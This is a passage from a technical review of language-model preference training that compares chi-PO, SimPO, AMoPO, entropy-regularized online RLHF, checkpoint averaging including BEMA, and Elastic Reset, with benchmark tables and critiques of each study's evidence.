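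Results from other groups are mixed. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* found that χPO also avoided overoptimization on summarization at $\beta = 0.01$. On dialogue, GPT-4 preferred χPO's responses 67.2% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO's. χPO had the highest win rate on AlpacaEval 2, at 6.9%, but the lowest score on MT-Bench, another chat benchmark. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) report in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* that they could not reproduce the χPO results, but they give no details.

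### Removing the reference model

While χPO strengthened the pull toward the reference model, SimPO, from 2024, removed it. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

where $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens and $\gamma$ is a target margin. The loss compares the average log-probability per token, and training needs only one model in memory. Its sigmoid still flattens as the margin grows, but nothing in the loss records where the policy started.

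Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) extended this approach in *AMoPO* to several qualities at once, such as helpfulness and correctness, and tested the effect of adding back a reference model. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, 7B | Arena-Hard, 7B | AlpacaEval 2, 14B | Arena-Hard, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMoPO | 58.5% | 64.4% | 63.9% | 73.4% |
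| AMoPO with a reference model | 43.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% | 65.6% |
| AMoPO without length normalization | 40.5% | 62.0% | 50.3% | 72.0% |
| SimPO | 56.1% | 64.2% | 58.6% | 67.8% |
| DPO | 41.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% | 66.8% |

Adding the reference model lowered every score, but some of the drop may come from poor tuning. The 7-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 45.2% on AlpacaEval 2 before preference training, so both DPO and AMoPO with a reference model made it worse on that test. Adding a reference model also changes the scale of the implicit rewards, so the best $\beta$ may differ, and the ablation reports no separate search for it. The results support the claim that a short offline run can produce good chat responses without a reference model. They provide little evidence about how far such a model moves from its starting point or what it loses during training.

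### Reference-free training online

Çağatan and Akgün tested whether training without a reference model also works when the policy generates its own responses. They first showed that SimPO, without its length normalization and target margin, follows from an objective that replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, or randomness:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big), \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) \propto e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

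This is the solution to the usual objective with a reference model that assigns every response the same probability. The entropy bonus therefore does not discourage the policy from writing gibberish that the reward model scores highly.

They then optimized this objective online with RLOO, training Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. With a KL penalty, training was stable at a learning rate of 0.000001 for all three model sizes. With the entropy bonus, that rate led to overoptimization. The outcome at lower rates depended on the size of the model:

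- The models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters trained stably at 0.0000001. The smaller one did about as well with no entropy bonus at all, so the low learning rate was probably what kept it stable.
- The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized even at 0.00000005, with all six strengths of the bonus, and never beat its supervised starting point.

Çağatan and Akgün narrowed PPO's clipping range from 0.2 to 0.0001 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but successive policies still moved further and further apart and the model eventually overoptimized. Even a very tight clip does not pull the policy back toward an earlier model.

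The two regularizers respond to drift in opposite ways. The KL penalty grows when the policy moves into text that is unlikely under the reference model, while the entropy bonus is larger for responses that are unlikely under the policy itself. With a coefficient of 0.1, the bonus is 0.1 for a response with an average log-probability of −1 per token and 0.5 for one with an average of −5. Reversing the sign of the bonus stabilized the smallest model at the higher learning rate but did not stabilize the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Each setting was run only once, on a single task, so the odd pattern across model sizes may be partly due to chance.

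SimPO was also sensitive to the learning rate offline. On the same summarization data, the one-billion-parameter model overoptimized at every target margin with a learning rate of 0.000001, which suits DPO, and larger margins made the problem worse. SimPO performed much better at 0.0000002.

Çağatan and Akgün suggest that in offline training the reference model mainly supplies a margin for each pair, which SimPO's fixed $\gamma$ can partly replace. In their DPO run, the reference model's average log-odds between the chosen and rejected responses stayed within a fairly narrow range. But a fixed margin cannot adapt to easy and hard pairs, and it leaves the learning rate and the length of training as the main limits on how far the policy moves. In online training, the policy can keep finding new responses that the reward model overrates, and those limits were not reliable enough to replace the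 KL penalty.

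## Averaging the weights of the released model

A lower learning rate reduces the random jitter in a model's final weights but slows training. Averaging the weights over many steps reduces the jitter without slowing training, and it requires no bootstrapped target or reference model. Because the loss doesn't depend on the average, developers can compute the average after training from saved checkpoints.

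### Noise reduction in one dimension

Suppose a single weight has a best value $m$, and training leaves it at $m$ plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, drawn independently at every step. An EMA with coefficient $\alpha$ gives the value from $k$ steps ago a share of $\alpha(1-\alpha)^k$. The variances of independent terms add, each multiplied by its squared share, so the variance of the average is

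$$\sigma^2\alpha^2\sum_{k\ge 0}(1-\alpha)^{2k} = \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}\,\sigma^2$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, the variance falls to 0.5% of its original value and the typical error to 7%.

The drawback of averaging is delay. If the best value moves steadily, the average trails it by the mean lag, which is 99 steps here. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, gives the same variance formula and notes that the average moves at the same speed as a steady drift but lags behind it.

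Even a slow drift can cancel the benefit of averaging. If the noise has variance 1 and the best value moves by 0.01 per step, the latest weight has an expected squared error of about 1. The average with $\alpha = 0.01$ has almost no noise left, but it lags the best value by 0.99, so its expected squared error is 0.985. A faster average with $\alpha = 0.07$ keeps more noise but has an expected squared error of only 0.054. A slow average therefore works best at the end of training, when the weights have nearly stopped improving.

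### Correlated noise and leftover initial weights

Real noise is not independent, because each update starts from the weights that the previous one left. If the correlation between errors $k$ steps apart is $c^k$, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}\cdot\frac{1+c(1-\alpha)}{1-c(1-\alpha)}\,\sigma^2$$

| Correlation between consecutive steps | Variance left when $\alpha = 0.01$ |
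|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 8.7% |
| 0.99 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 91% |

In gradient descent on a quadratic loss, the correlation between successive iterates is 1 minus the learning rate times the curvature. Averaging therefore removes most of the noise in high-curvature directions but little of it in flat ones. A lower learning rate raises the correlation and also shrinks the noise itself, so averaging helps less.

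In *Practical Guidelines for Model Merging in LLMs Pre-Training*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues found this pattern in pretraining. Simple averages of checkpoints consistently helped while the learning rate was constant, but the gains shrank sharply once it began to decay. They link the smaller gains to checkpoints becoming more alike. Preference training often uses a decaying learning rate, as the TR-DPO runs did, so averaging may help less there.

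Besides reducing noise, an average can help by retaining part of the initial weights. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), a study of image models, shows that an EMA started from the initial weights equals an interpolation between those weights and an average of the later ones. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the initial weights still make up 37% of the average after 100 steps. Moving back toward the initial weights can restore abilities that training damaged, and WARP includes an interpolation stage for this purpose. If a slow average improves a short run, the remaining share of the initial weights may be the reason.

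### BEMA's correction for lag

In *EMA Without the Lag*, Block and Zhang (2025) tried to keep the noise reduction and remove the delay with a bias-corrected exponential moving average (BEMA). They were concerned with noise because a language model generates each token from its own earlier output, so small errors can grow over a response even when the loss on individual tokens is low. Their earlier paper with three others, *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023), modelled late training as a random walk, in which errors stay correlated for a long time. It found that averaging could still reduce the variance considerably, depending on the averaging rate.

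The theory behind BEMA treats the loss as a quadratic with its minimum at $m$, and training as a continuous process. In one dimension, with curvature $a$ and noise of strength $s$, the weight follows

$$d\theta_t = a(m-\theta_t)\,dt + s\,dW_t$$

where $W_t$ is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The first term pulls the weight toward the minimum and the second makes it jitter. Adding up all the changes from time 0 to time $T$, dividing by $aT$ and rearranging gives

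$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T\theta_t\,dt + \frac{\theta_T-\theta_0}{aT} = m + \frac{s\,W_T}{aT}$$

The left side contains the plain average of the weights and a correction proportional to the total distance travelled. The right side is the minimum plus an error that averages to zero, so the correction removes the bias from the early weights. The error has variance $s^2/(a^2T)$, and Block and Zhang prove that no unbiased estimate based on the same trajectory can have a lower variance.

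The table shows expected squared errors for $a = 1$ and $s^2 = 2$, when training starts 10 units from the minimum. With these values, the jitter of the latest weight settles at a variance of 1. (Block and Zhang's printed error formula for the latest weight lacks a factor of one half that appears in their covariance lemma. The table includes it.)

| Training time | Latest weight | Plain average | Corrected average |
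|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 19.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.030 | 0.020 |

The correction helps most early on, when the plain average still contains many poor weights, but only if training starts far from the minimum. If it starts only 1 unit away, the plain average has an error of 0.57 at time 2, while the corrected average still has an error of 1.0. Preference training often changes a model only slightly, so it may be closer to this case.

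The curvature of a language model is a matrix far too large to store, so the practical method replaces it with a single number that changes over time. With the default settings, BEMA computes

$$\hat\theta_t = \bar\theta_t + b_t(\theta_t-\theta_0), \qquad b_t = (10+t)^{-0.2}$$

where $\bar\theta_t$ is an EMA whose coefficient also declines, as $(10+t)^{-0.5}$. Block and Zhang update both only every 400 training steps to save time.

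### Results from supervised fine-tuning

Block and Zhang trained only with supervised fine-tuning, used no preference data, and left RLHF to future work. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model for two epochs on about 930,000 examples of good responses, with two seeds. They tested it on 64 yes-or-no reading questions from BoolQ, 128 GSM8K problems and 14 high-school subjects from the MMLU knowledge test, sampling 50 answers to each question. They applied each averaging method to checkpoints saved from the same training runs, so differences between runs could not affect the comparison.

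Block and Zhang report their scores only as plotted curves. On Qwen, plain averaging at first lowered the loss more slowly than no averaging, but it eventually reached a lower test loss. BEMA improved on both in training loss, test loss and peak scores on BoolQ and GSM8K, and it reached a given accuracy in fewer steps. A correction with a power of 0.2 beat plain averaging on all three tests, but a stronger one with a power of 0.1 made BoolQ scores collapse. Training at a constant learning rate and then applying BEMA gave the best results, which supports the view that averaging can replace some of the noise reduction from learning-rate decay.

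The results for the other models give weaker support. BEMA lowered the loss for the one-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, but the unaveraged model beat both averages in several of the tests that required generating answers, especially with Llama. Block and Zhang note that these models often failed to format their answers correctly. BEMA helped Gemma on BoolQ, particularly with the averaging turned off. In that setting, $\bar\theta_t$ is just the current weights and the correction pushes the model further in the direction it has already moved, so the gain cannot come from averaging out noise.

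Interpolation may also explain part of the result on Qwen. Two epochs took about 7,270 steps, enough for 18 updates of the average. If $t$ counts training steps, as the published algorithm indicates, the pretrained weights still make up 70% of $\bar\theta_t$ at the end, and even after the correction the model is less than halfway from the pretrained weights to the final ones. Consistent with this, Block and Zhang found that the setting with the best test scores also had a substantially higher loss on the training task, and that updating the average less often had a regularizing effect. Comparing the model with a simple interpolation between the first and last checkpoints would show how much of the gain came from reducing noise.

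### Averaging checkpoints after preference training

In *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging*, Yu and Choi (2025) ran a small ablation of weight averaging after preference training. They trained small adapters on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model with SimPO, using Anthropic's dialogue data, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for 28,641 steps. SimPO has no reference model, so the averages could affect only the final model.

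They compared equally weighted averages with averages that gave more weight to checkpoints with lower training loss. Half of the overall score came from ToxiGen, a test of recognizing toxic text, and half from two versions of TruthfulQA, a test of resisting common misconceptions. Both averages in the table use five checkpoints spaced 3,000 steps apart.

| Model | ToxiGen | TruthfulQA, one correct answer | TruthfulQA, several correct answers | Overall |
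|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 51.3% | 29.0% | 45.8% | 44.4% |
| Final checkpoint | 55.5% | 32.4% | 51.0% | 48.6% |
| Equal average | 55.5% | 33.5% | 51.1% | 48.9% |
| Best loss-weighted average | 55.4% | 34.5% | 51.4% | 49.2% |

The equal average gained 0.3 points over the final checkpoint and the best weighted average gained 0.6, compared with 4.3 points from preference training. On the version of TruthfulQA with one correct answer per question, the best average answered 17 more of the 817 questions correctly. Yu and Choi chose the number of checkpoints, their spacing and the weights by scoring many candidates on the same tests, so the best result is probably somewhat inflated.

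When Yu and Choi repeated the evaluation on different hardware, the final checkpoint's overall score was about 49.0% instead of 48.6%, a slightly larger difference than the whole gain from equal averaging. In the second evaluation, they also tried three more elaborate merging methods, and all three scored below the final checkpoint. One was spherical interpolation, which helped in WARP, where the merged changes were almost perpendicular. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run have probably moved in much the same direction, so averaging them loses little length for spherical interpolation to restore.

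The averaged policies in Nash learning don't isolate the effect of averaging the output, because the average was also the opponent during training.

According to *SmolLM3*, Hugging Face made its released model by averaging checkpoints from preference training with APO, a relative of DPO, and then combining 90% of the result with 10% of an earlier checkpoint that handled long texts well. The merged model recovered the base model's score on RULER, a long-context test, for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The second merge was meant to restore an ability, so the recovery is evidence for interpolating with an earlier model, but it is little evidence about whether averaging checkpoints reduces noise.

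### BEMA weights as DPO's reference model

An experimental callback in TRL, described in Hugging Face's *BEMA for Reference Model*, computes BEMA weights during DPO training and can copy them into the reference model at intervals. The copying is off by default. When a developer turns it on, the BEMA weights and the reference model both update every 400 steps unless the developer changes the intervals.

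These defaults suit long runs. In the 477-step epoch of TR-DPO's Llama 3 experiments, the reference model would move only once, at step 400, when the EMA coefficient is 0.05 and the correction $b_t$ is 0.30. That update would move it about 35% of the way from the starting model to the policy. TR-DPO did best in those experiments with 14 full refreshes.

The documentation recommends turning the correction off by setting `bias_power` to 0, but in the formula on the same page, a power of 0 makes $b_t = 1$, the strongest correction available. Block and Zhang obtain the plain average with an infinite power.

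The documentation reports no experiments with this option. Block and Zhang's experiments do not test it either, because their average had no influence on training, whereas a DPO reference model does. Their theory does not apply because BEMA estimates the minimum of a fixed loss, but updating the reference model changes the loss, and DPO on clean labels has no finite minimum.

The evidence for moving the reference comes from TR-DPO and similar experiments, which mostly used hard copies or plain averages. No comparison shows whether a corrected average makes a better reference than either. A good estimate of the current solution may even be a poor reference for learned preferences, because the more closely the reference follows the policy, the less it restrains overoptimization.

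### Elastic Reset

*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie et al., 2023) keeps an EMA of the policy during RLHF and uses it to pull the policy back. Every $n$ steps, the method resets the policy to the EMA and then resets the EMA to the initial model. The value network keeps its weights, which helps the policy recover after a reset. Elastic Reset reduces the policy's distance from the initial model, whereas with a moving reference model the KL penalty no longer includes the distance the policy has already travelled.

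The first test chained two small translation models, one from French to English and one from English to German. Training rewarded only the final German, so the intermediate English could deteriorate. The scores are averages over five seeds of BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

| Training | German (the task) | English (drift) |
|---|---|---|
| English model frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
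| REINFORCE | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| REINFORCE with KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| REINFORCE with translation practice | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| REINFORCE with Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset kept almost all of the gain in German and ended with English as good as the frozen model's. The runs ended at step 50,000, only 4,000 steps after the second reset, so the English had little time to deteriorate again. The earlier training curves are still evidence for the method, because the English did not fall back to its previous low after the first reset.

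The other two tests compared Elastic Reset with PPO on language models. In the first, a small GPT-2 model completed film reviews and earned more reward for positive ones. In the second, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model learned to answer technical questions, using a reward model trained on Stack Exchange users' votes. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the original text, so a rise indicates drift.

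| Measure | Starting model | PPO | Elastic Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, reward | 0.489 | 0.596 ± 0.02 | 0.611 ± 0.02 |
| Film reviews, perplexity | 32.45 | 33.45 ± 0.40 | 33.32 ± 0.23 |
| Technical answers, reward gain | 0 | 0.81 ± 0.06 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Technical answers, perplexity | 4.43 | 4.62 | 4.57 |
| HumanEval programming problems | 11.0% | 7.8% | 11.0% |

The final scores on film reviews are too close to show which method is better. During training, though, Elastic Reset had lower perplexity than PPO at every level of reward. The LLaMA result is more striking because PPO damaged the model's programming ability and Elastic Reset did not, but the difference is about five of HumanEval's 164 problems. The error ranges for reward cover three reward models, not repeated training runs. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation relies on the kind of reward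 used in training, so it could miss overoptimization.

In an ablation on film reviews, resetting only to the average worked better than resetting straight to the initial model at low reward, but worse at high reward. The full method did better than either. Without any KL penalty, it roughly matched PPO's best result with one.

The published averaging rates do not easily explain these results. An EMA with a decay of 0.99 or 0.995 lags the policy by 99 or 199 steps, yet the resets were more than 20,000 updates apart. If the average updated at every step, as the paper states, it would be almost a copy of the latest policy by the time of each reset. The effect of returning the average to the initial model would also have faded long before then, so omitting that return should have made no difference in the ablation. Perhaps the code updated the average less often. Averaging the last few hundred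 steps may also remove much of the drift, which would make jitter a large part of what the tests measured, but that would not explain the ablation. Anyone who reimplements the method should measure how far each reset moves the policy.
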